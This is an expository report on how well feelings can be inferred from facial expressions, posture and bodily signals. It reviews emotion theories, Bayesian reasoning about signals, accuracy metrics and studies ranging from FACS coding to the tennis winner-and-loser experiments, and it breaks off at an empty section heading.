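# Inferring a person's feelings from body language and brain measurements

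## What a feeling is and how a guess about one is checked

People work out what others feel from faces, posture, tone of voice and what they know of the situation. Psychologists have studied for about a century how well people do this, and technology companies have built software that tries to do the same from video. Neuroscientists instead record brain activity and train a decoder, a statistical model that estimates a mental state from a recording. Each method produces a guess about something the guesser cannot observe directly, so we first need to define what is being guessed and how to tell whether the guess is wrong.

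When a colleague scowls at her screen, someone who wants to ask her a favour has to guess whether she is angry, concentrating or in pain.

Her feeling is what the state is like for her. An emotion, such as anger or fear, is a larger episode that may include a feeling but also bodily changes, facial movement and action (she starts hitting the keys harder). A mood lasts longer and need not be about anything in particular; she may have been irritable since breakfast, and not about anything on the screen. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm she feels. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a long review of the evidence on faces, treats valence and arousal as present in every waking moment, even when there is no emotion. The onlooker could therefore judge both correctly and still not know whether she is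 angry or has a toothache, since both are unpleasant and can be highly activating. A good reading of valence might still distinguish either one from absorbed concentration.

A preference is what she would choose over something else, whether or not it feels better. She may find the spreadsheet maddening and still prefer finishing it to being relieved of it.

### Where the scowl comes from

Psychologists do not agree on what an emotion is. Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, write that after some 150 years of work, scientists agree on little except that emotions are worth studying. Three accounts matter here because their supporters explain a scowl differently and so disagree about what reading it requires.

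Basic emotion theorists, the best known of whom is the psychologist Paul Ekman, hold that a small set of distinct emotions evolved because each helped our ancestors to meet a common threat. *Basic emotions or constructed emotions* (van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger, 2025) lists five on which these theorists largely agree: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. They think each has its own signal, bodily response and function. On this view, a typical angry face has brows drawn together, wide eyes and tight lips, and real angry faces vary but stay close enough to that type for an onlooker to recognise them. The theorists know that people sometimes smile when furious and scowl when confused, and they attribute such cases to influences outside the emotion, such as manners, an effort to hide it, or local habits of expression. Allowing for these influences, they predict that a signal will appear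 in most episodes of its own emotion and seldom elsewhere.

Appraisal theorists start a step earlier, with how a person evaluates her situation, such as whether it is new and whether it helps or hinders what she is trying to do. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which particular appraisals directly produce particular elements of the facial expression. An observer then works backwards, inferring first the appraisals and then the emotion. Suppose that a lowered brow comes from judging that something is in the way. An angry colleague and a colleague stuck on a hard formula would then share the brow but differ elsewhere in the face, and an onlooker would do better to ask what is in the person's way than which emotion she has. According to Barrett and colleagues, researchers have found links between appraisals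 and facial movements, but the links are less consistent and less specific than the theory requires, and there is very little evidence that the appraisals cause the movements.

The third account, the theory of constructed emotion, comes from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who led that review and so is a party to the dispute. She drops the assumption that anger is one kind of event with one kind of signal. As Barrett and Lida describe it, the brain is always regulating the body's use of energy, and it makes sense of signals from inside and outside the body with concepts that it assembles from past experience to fit the present situation. An instance of anger is one product of that process. (In earlier versions of the theory, people turned raw feelings of valence and arousal into emotions by categorising them. In the current version, valence and arousal are features that the brain computes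 during the process.) Constructionists expect angry people's facial movements to vary a great deal, and to vary with the situation rather than around a typical expression. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) opens with a tightly cropped photograph of a woman who seems to be screaming in terror. The uncropped picture shows the tennis player Serena Williams, who has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open. According to Barrett, a scowl is also ambiguous, and viewers may take it for sadness, concentration, hunger or a wish to be left alone.

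Researchers have tried several times to reconcile the two rival theories, basic and constructed emotion. Van Heijst and colleagues, for example, argue that the basic theory explains emotion and the constructed theory explains feeling, so the two might supplement each other. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) reject this in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*. They say that dividing emotion into objective bodily states and subjective feelings misrepresents their theory, and that the two positions rest on incompatible assumptions. Keeping the words "emotion" and "feeling" apart is still useful, and doesn't require accepting the reconciliation. For someone observing another person, much of the dispute is about frequency. Both sides accept that angry people sometimes scowl and that people sometimes scowl for other reasons. They disagree about how often, and about whether the answer for one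 office on one afternoon holds anywhere else.

### From the scowl back to the anger

Reliability is how often a signal appears when the emotion is present, such as the share of the colleague's angry moments in which she scowls. Specificity is how rarely the signal appears otherwise, which can be measured as the share of her other moments in which she does not scowl. Barrett and colleagues adopt cut-offs from earlier researchers and call a reliability of 70 to 90% strong, 40 to 69% moderate and 20 to 39% weak. They also point out that a person who scowls all day will scowl in every one of her angry moments, so anyone who looks only at those moments will wrongly conclude that her scowl is a very good sign of anger.

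Reasoning from a known emotion to the signal it is likely to produce is forward inference, and reliability is a fact about that direction. The onlooker needs reverse inference, from the signal back to the emotion behind it. The two probabilities are easy to confuse and can lie far apart. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(anger | scowl) = P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) ÷ P(scowl)

The vertical bar means "given". The last term, the overall frequency of scowls, is the sum of the angry scowls and all the others:

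P(scowl) = P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) + P(scowl | no anger) × P(no anger)

Some invented figures illustrate the rule. Suppose the colleague is angry 5% of the time, and she scowls in 30% of her angry moments and 5% of the rest. Out of 2,000 moments, she is angry in 100 and scowls in 30 of them. She also scowls in 95 of the 1,900 moments when she is not angry. The onlooker therefore sees 125 scowls, 30 of them angry, so the probability that a scowl means anger is 30/125, or 0.24. Seeing a scowl raises the probability of anger from 0.05 to 0.24, but an onlooker who took every scowl for anger would still be wrong about three times in four.

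If the false-alarm rate, the share of non-angry moments in which she scowls, fell from 5% to 1%, the misleading scowls would drop from 95 to 19. The angry scowls would stay at 30, so the probability that a scowl signals anger would rise to 30/49, about 0.61. Improving the reliability instead does less. If she scowled in 90% of her angry moments and the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, the probability would be only 0.49. When an emotion is rare, the moments without it are so numerous that even a low false-alarm rate can produce more misleading scowls than angry ones. This is why specificity deserves more attention than it has had. Barrett and colleagues rated the reliability of adults' spontaneous facial expressions as weak and could only list their specificity as unknown.

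It also explains how a statistically solid finding can be nearly useless to the onlooker. In the invented case, she scowls six times as often when angry as when not. Any decent-sized experiment would detect that difference, but she would still be angry only about a quarter of the times she scowled. The absence of a scowl is even weaker evidence. She doesn't scowl in 70 of her 100 angry moments, and not seeing a scowl lowers the probability of anger only from 0.05 to just under 0.04.

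Context can change the base rate, the share of the time that she is angry. If the onlooker knows that she has just opened an insulting email, he might start from 30% rather than 5%, and with the original scowling rates his answer becomes 0.72. A constructionist would say that context also changes the scowling rates themselves, which were 30% when she is angry and 5% when she is not. Perhaps she scowls freely when alone and hardly ever in front of her manager, in which case no single pair of rates fits every situation. A basic emotion theorist would expect the rates to be much steadier. Barrett and Lida make a related complaint about the word "anger", which can mean a whole category of episodes or one episode in one person. The onlooker is judging one episode using rates that describe a category.

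### Scoring the guesses

Measuring how accurately a person or a decoder guesses feelings requires many guesses and something to compare them with. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) criticize researchers for conflating how people produce expressions, how accurately observers read the emotion behind them, and how observers respond to a face's appearance regardless of what the person feels. If ninety out of a hundred people look at a photograph of a scowling actor and call the expression anger, their agreement doesn't show that they can tell when someone is angry, because the actor may have felt nothing. Researchers usually judge accuracy by comparing guesses with self-reports, which are people's own statements or ratings of what they feel, though these are also open to doubt.

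When the answers are categories, the simplest score is percent correct, which has to be compared with the score expected by chance. Blind guessing is right half the time with two equally common options and about 17% of the time with six, so 40% correct is poor in the first case and respectable in the second. Percent correct is harder to interpret when some categories are more common than others. In the earlier example of 2,000 moments, an onlooker who says "angry" at every scowl and "not angry" otherwise is right about 30 angry moments and 1,805 others, or 92% of the total. Someone who says "not angry" every time without looking scores 95%. One remedy is to calculate the percentage correct for each category and average the two, which more fairly reflects what each person knows. The onlooker then scores 62.5% (the average of 30% for angry moments and 95% for the rest), and the person who never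 looked scores 50%.

Valence and arousal are reported as ratings on a scale, and guesses about them are usually scored with the Pearson correlation, r. This is the covariance of the guesses and the reports divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. A high r means that the guesses rise and fall with the reports, but they can still be far from the reported values. If the colleague rates her valence at four moments as 2, 4, 6 and 8, where 0 is very unpleasant and 10 very pleasant, and a decoder outputs 5, 5.5, 6 and 6.5, the correlation is 1 even though the decoder put her worst moment in the middle of the scale.

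The concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC, also penalises differences in mean and in scale:

CCC = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the means of the reports and the guesses, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. The CCC is 1 only if every guess equals its report. For the four moments above, it is about 0.43. Shifting the decoder's guesses so that the means match would raise it only to 0.47, so most of the shortfall from 1 comes from the guesses spanning a narrower range than the reports.

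Which score is better depends on the use. Correlation is enough for learning which of two afternoons went better for her. An assistant told to step in whenever her valence falls below 3 would need something closer to the agreement that the CCC measures. With this decoder, it would never step in, because the outputs never drop below 5.

That assistant raises this report's central question, which is whether better measurement could recover people's feelings well enough for an AI to act on them. The measurement might come from a camera, a brain scanner, electrodes inside the skull, or devices that so far have only been used in animals or proposed. How accurate it must be depends on what the AI would do. If the probability that she is angry is 0.24, stepping in is worthwhile only if the benefit of helping at the right moment is more than about three times the harm of interrupting at the wrong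 one. At 0.61, stepping in is worthwhile even if the benefit is somewhat smaller than the harm. Offering to mute her notifications might meet the stricter condition at 0.24, but telling her manager that she is angry surely would not. Even if a decoder were always right about her anger, the AI would still have to work out whether she wants any help with it.

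## What the face shows and what observers read in it

Psychologists have studied facial expressions in two ways. In production studies, they record people who are feeling something and look at what their faces do. In perception studies, they show faces to observers and ask what the faces mean. Dawel and colleagues complain that the field has conflated the two. The reason is that if expressions evolved as signals, the ability to read them presumably evolved alongside them, so agreement among observers looked like indirect evidence about production. The direct evidence from production studies is a good deal weaker.

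### Scoring a face one movement at a time

To find out whether angry people scowl, a researcher needs a way of describing faces that doesn't already assume what they express. The standard one is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Ekman and his colleague Friesen published in 1978. It divides visible facial movement into numbered action units, each meant to correspond to one muscle or a small group of muscles. Unit 1 raises the inner corners of the eyebrows, unit 4 lowers the brows, unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. Coders watch a video and record which units are present and how strongly. A basic emotion theorist can then write a prediction as a list of units, such as 6 and 12 for happiness. Together these two units make the Duchenne smile, which has wrinkles at the outer corners of the eyes. FACS doesn't specify whether any combination of units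 expresses an emotion.

Coding facial movements is slow. Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, say that five seconds of video takes 30 to 45 minutes to code. Coders also train for many weeks, after which, according to Barrett and colleagues, agreement between experts approaches .80 for individual units. Electrodes on the skin can detect contractions too small to see, but people tolerate only a few of them at once. When Barrett and colleagues surveyed the research, nobody had used electrodes to study faces in everyday life.

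Software is much faster. On posed, well-lit, front-facing images it agrees with expert coders more than 90% of the time. On everyday images it does worse: in a 2017 competition, accuracy fell below 83% and F1 below .65. F1 combines precision, the share of the software's detections that are right, with recall, the share of real movements that it detects. A program that hardly ever reports a movement can have high accuracy, because most movements are absent most of the time, but its F1 will be poor. Manokara and colleagues ran a commercial program that scores 25 action units and checked 264 clips by hand. Only ten units reached an F1 of .65, and they discarded the other fifteen. (The lowered brow of a scowl was not among the ten, though clips of people recalling pleasant events are hardly the best place to look for it.)

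Software can also mistake the shape of a face for a movement. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) excluded seven people because the program's readings for them were implausibly high throughout. When they examined such readings, they found that the program could read eyebrow shape or make-up as a raised inner brow, and so as sadness, and naturally large eyes as fear.

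### How often the predicted face appears

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) is the most thorough count, pooling studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise in three meta-analyses. The first counted only full expressions scored with FACS and found an average co-occurrence with the emotion of .13, meaning that the complete predicted face appeared in about 13 of every 100 emotional episodes. The second also included partial expressions and other scoring systems, and the figure rose to .23. The third compared how strongly people said they felt the emotion with how strongly the predicted expression showed, and found an average correlation of .30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. An earlier, smaller version of the analysis, covering 47 studies and 3,599 people, had given .19 and .32, so adding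 studies has not changed the results much.

These figures leave out the false positives that come with accepting partial expressions. Counting a lowered brow alone as anger will identify more of the colleague's angry moments than requiring a complete scowl, but it will presumably also mislabel more of the moments when she is squinting at a formula. It is hard to say how many more, because most of the original studies did not report how often the face appeared without the emotion.

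Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial expressions. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They estimate that the association is up to 1.5 times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology and stronger than about three quarters of the effects in earlier meta-analyses from social and personality psychology. They also object to some of Durán and Fernández-Dols's decisions about which studies to include. For example, the main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement, and the primary analyses left out studies comparing the same person's face at different moments.

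The last objection seems important for anyone who wants to monitor one person over time. Suppose Anna's face barely moves and Ben's moves a great deal, but each face closely follows its owner's feelings. Faces would look uninformative if we compared Anna with Ben, but not if we compared Anna on Monday with Anna on Tuesday. The .30 figure may therefore understate what an observer could learn from a familiar face.

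Still, an effect can be large by the standards of social psychology and too small to diagnose anyone. In a study of 100 people, a correlation of .30 or more in either direction would turn up by luck only about once in 400 attempts if faces and feelings were unrelated, so the link is real. Now pick two people from the study and bet that the one with the stronger expression felt the emotion more strongly. If both measures roughly follow a normal distribution, the chance of winning is

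P(right) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

With r = .30, this comes to about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With r = .20 (.30 divided by 1.5), it would be 56%. At r = .30, using the faces to estimate how strongly each person felt would give errors about 95% as large as guessing the average every time.

The two teams disagree less about the numbers than about how strong a link must be to count as reliable. Durán and Fernández-Dols were testing whether emotions produce their signals dependably enough to serve as a foundation for a science of emotion, and 13% is low for that purpose, however it compares with other findings in psychology. But Witkower and colleagues are right that there is a link.

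### Newer recordings

Later production studies have been larger and more varied, and they suggest that the strength of the link depends heavily on the emotion. Choi and colleagues showed film clips to 148 Korean adults, who sat alone in front of a webcam and afterwards rated what they had felt. The correlation between face and self-report was .43 for joy, .28 for anxiety and a statistically non-significant .14 for sadness. The sad clips did make people sad, with a median sadness rating of 7.3 on a scale from 0 to 9. Yet the software's median score for negative expression was 0.18 during these clips, almost the same as the 0.17 during neutral ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that sitting and watching produces only faint expressions of sadness, which software may miss.

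The same study found that women smiled more than men at the funny clips but did not report significantly more joy. An observer who used the same scale to judge everyone's enjoyment from their smiles would have overestimated the women's enjoyment or underestimated the men's.

*Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* describes an experiment in which people talked on video calls. Speakers in the anger, joy and sadness conditions reported the intended feelings, but software found no significant difference in facial anger or facial sadness between the three conditions. It did find differences in facial joy, but not between the angry and joyful conversations. People evidently smile a good deal while talking about something that makes them angry, so detecting smiles would have been little help in telling those two kinds of conversation apart.

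To look for finer distinctions, Manokara and colleagues asked 163 Dutch speakers to recall an occasion for each of 22 positive emotions and describe it to a camera, alone in a room. The participants then picked the few seconds in which they thought they had expressed each emotion most intensely. The software could adequately score ten facial movements. Five emotions, including awe and admiration, had no characteristic movement among these ten. Nine had one that did not involve smiling, such as a raised chin for pride, and eight were distinguished partly by a smile.

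This is some evidence that pleasant feelings look different from one another, but the differences are small. The chin rose in 75% of the pride clips, only 6% more often than across the whole set. Among 22 equally common emotions, the chance that a random clip shows pride is 4.5%, and seeing the chin rise increases it to 4.8%. The largest effect was the raised cheek in amusement, which was 28% more likely than average and increases the chance of amusement from 4.5% to 5.8%. Manokara and colleagues also describe the effects as small, and expect larger ones when researchers compare positive emotions with negative ones. That fits the Korean data, in which positive expressions clearly outweighed negative ones during the funny clips and the reverse was true during the frightening ones. A camera seems more likely to detect whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant than which emotion it is.

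### Masking and faking

Basic emotion theorists explain part of the weakness by saying that people mask some emotions and fake others, so observers miss emotions that are there and see ones that aren't.

*Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* (Namba, Kabir and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which people feigned the Duchenne smile, which researchers long regarded as a mark of real happiness, and others in which happy people smiled without it. Two studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches show that the smile can fail to match a person's happiness even when nobody is pretending. The winners were presumably pleased throughout, but in the first study only 8 of 55 produced a Duchenne smile, all of them while interacting with somebody. In the second, 25 of 119 did. Whether a fighter was interacting with the audience predicted the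 smile better than how happy the fighter reported being.

Researchers can test how much masking matters by removing the audience. Namba and colleagues secretly filmed 31 Japanese students watching film clips alone, then asked permission to use the recordings. One student refused and a camera fault ruled out another, leaving 29. They found links between single facial movements and particular reported feelings, and suggested, for example, that raising the inner brows may be part of judging that something is new. Appraisal theorists would expect such links, but the sample is small.

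Infants are another test, because they can't deliberately hide or feign an expression. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave seven-month-olds a biscuit, took it away, and interpreted the scowls that followed as anger. One of the researchers later concluded with other colleagues that such movements accompany distress in general. Barrett and colleagues found the same loose link between expressions and feelings in the rest of the research on infants and young children, so social pretence can't be the whole explanation. People blind from birth also make a wide variety of spontaneous faces, much as sighted people do, but they are worse at posing the textbook expressions on request. This suggests that posing depends partly on having seen other people do it.

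When researchers ask sighted students in different countries to pose an emotion, the poses for anger, fear and surprise match the textbook expressions moderately to strongly, far better than spontaneous faces do. Someone pretending to be angry may well produce a better textbook scowl than someone who is angry, and a detector trained on posed photographs would then give the pretender a higher score for anger.

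### What actors do

Professional actors' portrayals of emotions are less stereotyped than those of students. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) used 604 photographs from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, who had given each actor a detailed situation to play. In one, a biker leaves a bar as a Porsche reverses into his motorcycle. Without seeing the photographs, 839 volunteers read the situations and rated each for 13 emotions, and the researchers assigned each situation to its highest-rated emotion. Three experts then coded the faces with FACS.

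The researchers scored how closely each face matched the predicted expression by dividing twice the number of shared action units by the number in the face plus the number in the prediction. If an actor shows four units, the prediction lists three, and two match, the score is 4/7, or 0.57. The median score was 0.50 for happiness and 0.44 for both fear and surprise. Awe scored 0.63, but from only two photographs. Every other emotion, including anger, scored below 0.40.

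Actors scowled in about 30% of the anger portrayals, and about half of all scowls appeared in portrayals of other emotions. Anger accounted for 128 of the 604 situations, or 21%, so seeing a scowl raised the probability of anger from 21% to about 50%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of anger given a scowl would be lower in an ordinary office, because anger is rarer there than in a book of dramatic portraits. In more intense situations, the actors' faces matched the predicted faces about as well, but the average share of matching faces that belonged to some other emotion rose from 58% to 77%, perhaps because the most intense situations evoked several emotions at once.

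The study is limited because still photographs lose the movement, and because the researchers took the emotion from readers' ratings of a script, since nobody had recorded what the actors felt. Barrett also co-wrote it. It does at least weaken the idea that skilled people trying to convey an emotion converge on the textbook face.

To examine how observers read these faces, Le Mau and colleagues also had 842 people rate the photographs alone and 845 rate them together with the written situation. Ratings of the combination had a median correlation of .84 with ratings of the situation and .66 with ratings of the face. So observers who had both relied more on the situation, except for anger, where the face contributed more.

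### How the list of answers shapes agreement

Those raters could score a face on all thirteen emotions or on none. Most perception studies have restricted observers' answers much more. In the usual forced-choice task, the researcher shows a photograph of someone posing a predicted expression and asks the participant to pick the matching word from a short list.

Elfenbein and Ambady's 2002 paper, the standard meta-analysis of such research, covered 87 studies with more than 22,000 participants from over 20 cultures. According to Barrett and colleagues' summary, observers agreed strongly with the predicted labels for faces from their own culture and moderately for faces from other cultures. All but four of the studies used forced choice, and only four used spontaneous faces. Since the people in the photographs were mostly not feeling the emotion, the results measure agreement about a pose.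 Most of the studies also did not report how often observers gave the same label to other faces.

One way a list of answer choices can raise agreement is by leaving out the words observers would have used themselves. Suppose 100 people see a scowl. Without a list, 40 would call it angry and the other 60 would say determined, puzzled or in pain. If they must choose from happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, and half of the 60 pick anger as the nearest word, agreement rises from 40% to 70% although nobody has changed their mind about the face. In a 1996 study by Carroll and Russell, participants who were told a story about someone determined or puzzled readily applied those words to scowling faces that other studies had used to represent anger.

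Happiness is usually the only pleasant word on the list, so an observer who can tell only pleasant from unpleasant will always label the smile correctly. If he guesses at random among the other five words for the other five faces, he will average 33% correct over all six, twice the 17% expected from blind guessing. A score well above chance therefore doesn't show that observers read anything more than valence.

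The words offered in forced-choice tasks may teach participants the answer during the experiment. According to Barrett and colleagues, these tasks have produced agreement even when researchers made up both the emotion categories and the facial cues. When participants instead supply their own words, agreement with the expected label is moderate for posed faces and weak for spontaneous ones.

### Observers with little exposure to Western faces

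If people everywhere share the same facial expressions, those who have seen few outsiders should recognize them too. Ekman and his colleagues tested this in the South Pacific between 1969 and 1975. In all five samples given forced-choice tasks, the results strongly supported the predicted matches between faces and emotions. In a related study, Ekman asked Fore people in Papua New Guinea to show how their faces would look if they were in various stories. 34 American students then watched videos of nine of them and chose among six words for the emotion shown. The students identified happiness 73% of the time, sadness 68%, anger 51% and disgust 46%. Their scores for surprise (27%) and fear (18%) were near the 17% expected from guessing.

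Sorenson, who worked on the early studies, later described how researchers asked participants for a feeling word when they said that the woman in the photograph was just looking, or that a man was stupid. This prompting matters because people in some societies seem to describe faces mainly as actions and are less inclined to guess what is in someone's mind.

At least ten further experiments since 2008 have had more mixed results. On forced-choice tasks, agreement ranged from weak to strong depending on the emotion and the study. When Trobriand Islanders, who live off Papua New Guinea, could use their own words, they did not give the expected label more often than chance for any of five predicted faces. They consistently interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face, which Western textbooks label as fear, as a threat.

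The Hadza of Tanzania are of special interest because they hunt and gather in a landscape like the one where, on the evolutionary account, emotional expressions arose. Gendron and colleagues told them short stories and asked them to pick the matching face. Participants did better than chance when the wrong option differed in valence from the right one, such as a smile beside a scowl. Only 12 of the 27 participants who had the least contact with other cultures reliably matched the gasping face to the fear story. When asked to label the faces in their own words, Hadza participants called the scowl angry 65% of the time, but they often called the frown, the wrinkled nose and the gasp angry too. These samples are small, but they provide some evidence that people in remote societies read Western poses differently than Westerners do. No study has yet examined the faces that people in these societies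 spontaneously make during emotional episodes.

### More than six emotions

In their 2019 review, Barrett and colleagues concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl, though several technology companies claimed they could. Among the review's critics, Witkower and colleagues think the link between emotions and the classic six faces is stronger than such summaries suggest. Another critic, Alan Cowen, a psychologist who has worked with Dacher Keltner at Berkeley, thinks the classic six are the wrong focus. In *Toward a high-dimensional taxonomy of emotional experience and expression*, he argues that fifty years of debate about these six have obscured a much richer set of expressions.

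*What the Face Displays* (Cowen and Keltner, 2019) reports that expressions of the face and body can signal at least 28 kinds of emotion, based on 1,794 people's judgments of 1,500 photographs. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to six countries. Its 5,833 participants imitated expressions from thousands of natural images and rated them in their own languages for 48 emotions and mental states. A neural network given only the facial movements then found 28 dimensions of meaning.

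Both studies test what people see in faces, so even if their findings are right, they don't show what anyone felt. Barrett and colleagues had already objected that claims about twenty or more expressions rest on the same kinds of evidence as claims about six. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* comes closer to testing how people's expressions relate to their feelings. It analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish between reported experiences. A dimension that does so on average across tens of thousands of videos can still leave much doubt about what the person in any single video felt.

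The largest study on this side of the debate, by Cowen and colleagues (2021), used machine learning to analyse about six million videos from 12 regions of the world. They report that 16 facial expressions, such as those English speakers label awe or triumph, occur in similar contexts across the regions (quoted in Bownds, 2020). Fireworks, weddings and sporting competitions each had characteristic expressions, and all 12 regions shared 70% of the variation in these associations between context and expression.

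The 70% describes how similar the pattern was from region to region, so it isn't an accuracy rate. If people in all 12 regions were slightly more likely to look awed at fireworks than elsewhere, the pattern would be the same in every region, but an awed face would still be poor evidence of fireworks. Knowing the context also doesn't establish what someone feels, since some people are miserable at weddings. Bownds adds that the study used English categories and covered only the modern world, and concludes that it doesn't contradict Barrett's claim that emotions lack universal facial fingerprints. The study does count against the idea that facial expressions vary without limit from culture to culture.

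*Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that each side is right to reject the view it attributes to the other, and that they disagree less than they suppose. That seems about right for reading one person's face, since Cowen's work on contexts and Barrett's insistence on context both imply that an observer should look at the situation along with the face. Barrett and colleagues recommend following individuals through many ordinary situations, recording their faces, posture, gait, voice and bodily changes, and asking them to annotate the recordings with what they felt. With enough data, an observer could learn what a scowl usually means for one person at work, even if it has no general meaning.

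## What posture, movement and bodily signals add

The cropped photograph of Serena Williams in Barrett's paper leaves out both her body and the stadium, so we can't tell from it which of the two a viewer needs. The psychologists Aviezer, Trope and Todorov separated the two in *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions* (2012). In the first experiment, they showed people photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost a point. According to WGBH's *Victory or Defeat* (2012), Aviezer chose tennis because the stakes in top matches are very high and the players react at once.

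The researchers used an image search to find 88 photographs of winners and 88 of losers, then made three versions of each: the face alone, the body alone, and both together. A different group of 15 people saw each version and rated the valence of every picture from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive), with 5 as neutral. People who saw the body, with or without the face, rated winners as more positive than losers. People who saw only the face rated winners and losers about equally negative.

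The observers did not notice where their information came from. Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* reports that 8 of the 15 who saw the whole picture (53%) said they had relied on the face. The researchers also described the pictures to a separate group, who did not see them. Of this group, 80% expected to rely on the face alone, 20% on the face and body together, and nobody on the body alone.

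The researchers swapped the faces and bodies of winners and losers. Observers judged a winner's face on a loser's body as negative, and a loser's face on a winner's body as positive. Another experiment used faces from moments of pain, pleasure, victory, defeat, grief and joy. When observers saw these faces alone, they judged the positive ones to be even more negative than the negative ones. When the faces were on bodies, the judgements again followed the body. People's imitations of the faces also changed with the body. So the body apparently made observers see triumph or misery in the face itself.

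Todorov compares an intense expression to music played so loudly that the speakers distort it. A later study found that the faces still held some of the information this comparison suggests they had lost. In *Thrill of Victory or Agony of Defeat*, by Aviezer, Messinger and colleagues (2015), FACS experts who didn't know who had won coded four movements in the same 176 faces. Winners smiled more often than losers (27% against 10%) and opened their mouths wide more often (53% against 32%). They also lowered their brows slightly more often, though that difference could easily be chance, so reading a lowered brow as displeasure would not have helped identify the losers. A statistical model using only the smile and the open mouth sorted 65% of the faces correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

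Observers noticed how expressive the faces were but didn't use this to tell winners from losers. In a second experiment, the researchers told 25 people, correctly, that more expressive faces were more likely to come from good moments, told another 25 the opposite, and gave a third group of 25 no hint. None of the groups could distinguish winners from losers, and the ratings from the two groups given opposite hints correlated above .9. The researchers deliberately didn't say which movements to look for, so people might have done better with more specific instructions. Software that counted smiles and open mouths would have done better than these observers but still misjudged about one face in three.

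### How well the tennis result has held up

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments, including this one. They tested only whether observers rate winning bodies more positively than losing bodies, and the result replicated with a smaller effect. In the original experiment, the average difference between the two ratings was about 3.4 times its standard deviation across observers (t = 13.07, divided by the square root of 15). FORRT's entry on *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions*, in an online database of replications, gives t = 5.34 for the replication's 14 observers, or about 1.4 times the standard deviation, which is still a very large effect. If such differences are roughly normally distributed, about 92% of observers would on average rate winning bodies above losing ones. But each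 observer's ratings are averaged over many photographs, so an observer could show the effect and still misjudge a fair number of individual players.

Camerer and colleagues did not test the more surprising half of the result, that faces alone were useless, because it was a null result and their rules allowed them to test only statistically significant findings. The 2015 experiment found it again, but it used the same photographs and its team included two of the three original researchers.

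*I react to bodies but not faces* (Pillaud, Chassaing-Monjou and Cottin, 2026) reports five experiments that repeated the first tennis experiment and extended it to other tasks. The effect on valence ratings replicated, but FORRT lists the overall outcome as mixed, and the researchers call it a partial confirmation.

I would therefore be fairly confident that bodies show who won the point, and less confident that faces show nothing.

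Unlike posed faces, the photographs come with a real outcome, but nobody asked the players how they felt, so the observers' judgments could be checked only against who won the point. Someone who wins a point when she is about to lose the match may be more relieved than happy, or still miserable. The way the researchers found the photographs may also have made bodies seem more informative than they usually are. An image search for players "reacting to winning a point" turns up pictures that somebody has captioned that way, presumably often because a raised fist made the outcome obvious. A player who wins a point and walks quietly back to the baseline is less likely to be in the set.

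### Which features of the body matter

Most posture is hard to describe, and until recently researchers relied mainly on verbal descriptions such as "head bowed". Software can now locate a person's joints in ordinary video and calculate their angles and speeds. Poyo Solanas, Vaessen and de Gelder (2020), in *The role of computational and subjective features in emotional body expressions*, applied such a program to 56 one-second clips of male actors with blurred faces. The actors portrayed anger, fear or happiness, or did something neutral such as coughing or walking.

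For each feature, the researchers calculated how much every pair of clips differed, then checked whether pairs showing different emotions differed more than pairs showing the same one. The correlation was .26 for body symmetry and .25 for limb angles, but only .10 for acceleration and .09 for speed. Speed separated emotional clips from neutral ones, since the actors moved faster in all three emotions, but it was little help in telling the emotions apart. Posture was more useful for that, particularly for fear, in which the actors bent their limbs more than in anger or happiness.

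A classifier given each feature's average over the clip identified the right category 61% of the time, against 25% expected from guessing. It correctly identified 95% of the fearful clips but only 35% of the angry ones. When the researchers kept the frame-by-frame information, overall accuracy rose to 84% and accuracy for anger to 79%. An angry person's average posture over a second may therefore not be very distinctive, even if the way the posture changes is.

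Observers also rated the clips, and an important cue for them was whether the actor seemed to be moving towards them or away. This cue was especially good at separating anger from fear, perhaps because people who are angry at someone often approach, while frightened people often retreat. It is missing when the person stays put, such as a colleague who is angry while sitting at her desk.

The researchers obtained these accuracies using clips that earlier viewers had recognised more than 80% of the time, so the results describe how clear examples of acted emotion differ from one another. Speed may influence observers more than it should. In *Emotion categorization of body expressions in narrative scenarios*, Volkova, Mohler and colleagues (2014) showed people animated stick figures that reproduced actors' upper-body movements. Speed, movement span and the number of movement peaks explained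 much of the variation in which emotions the observers named.

### Recognising emotions without a face

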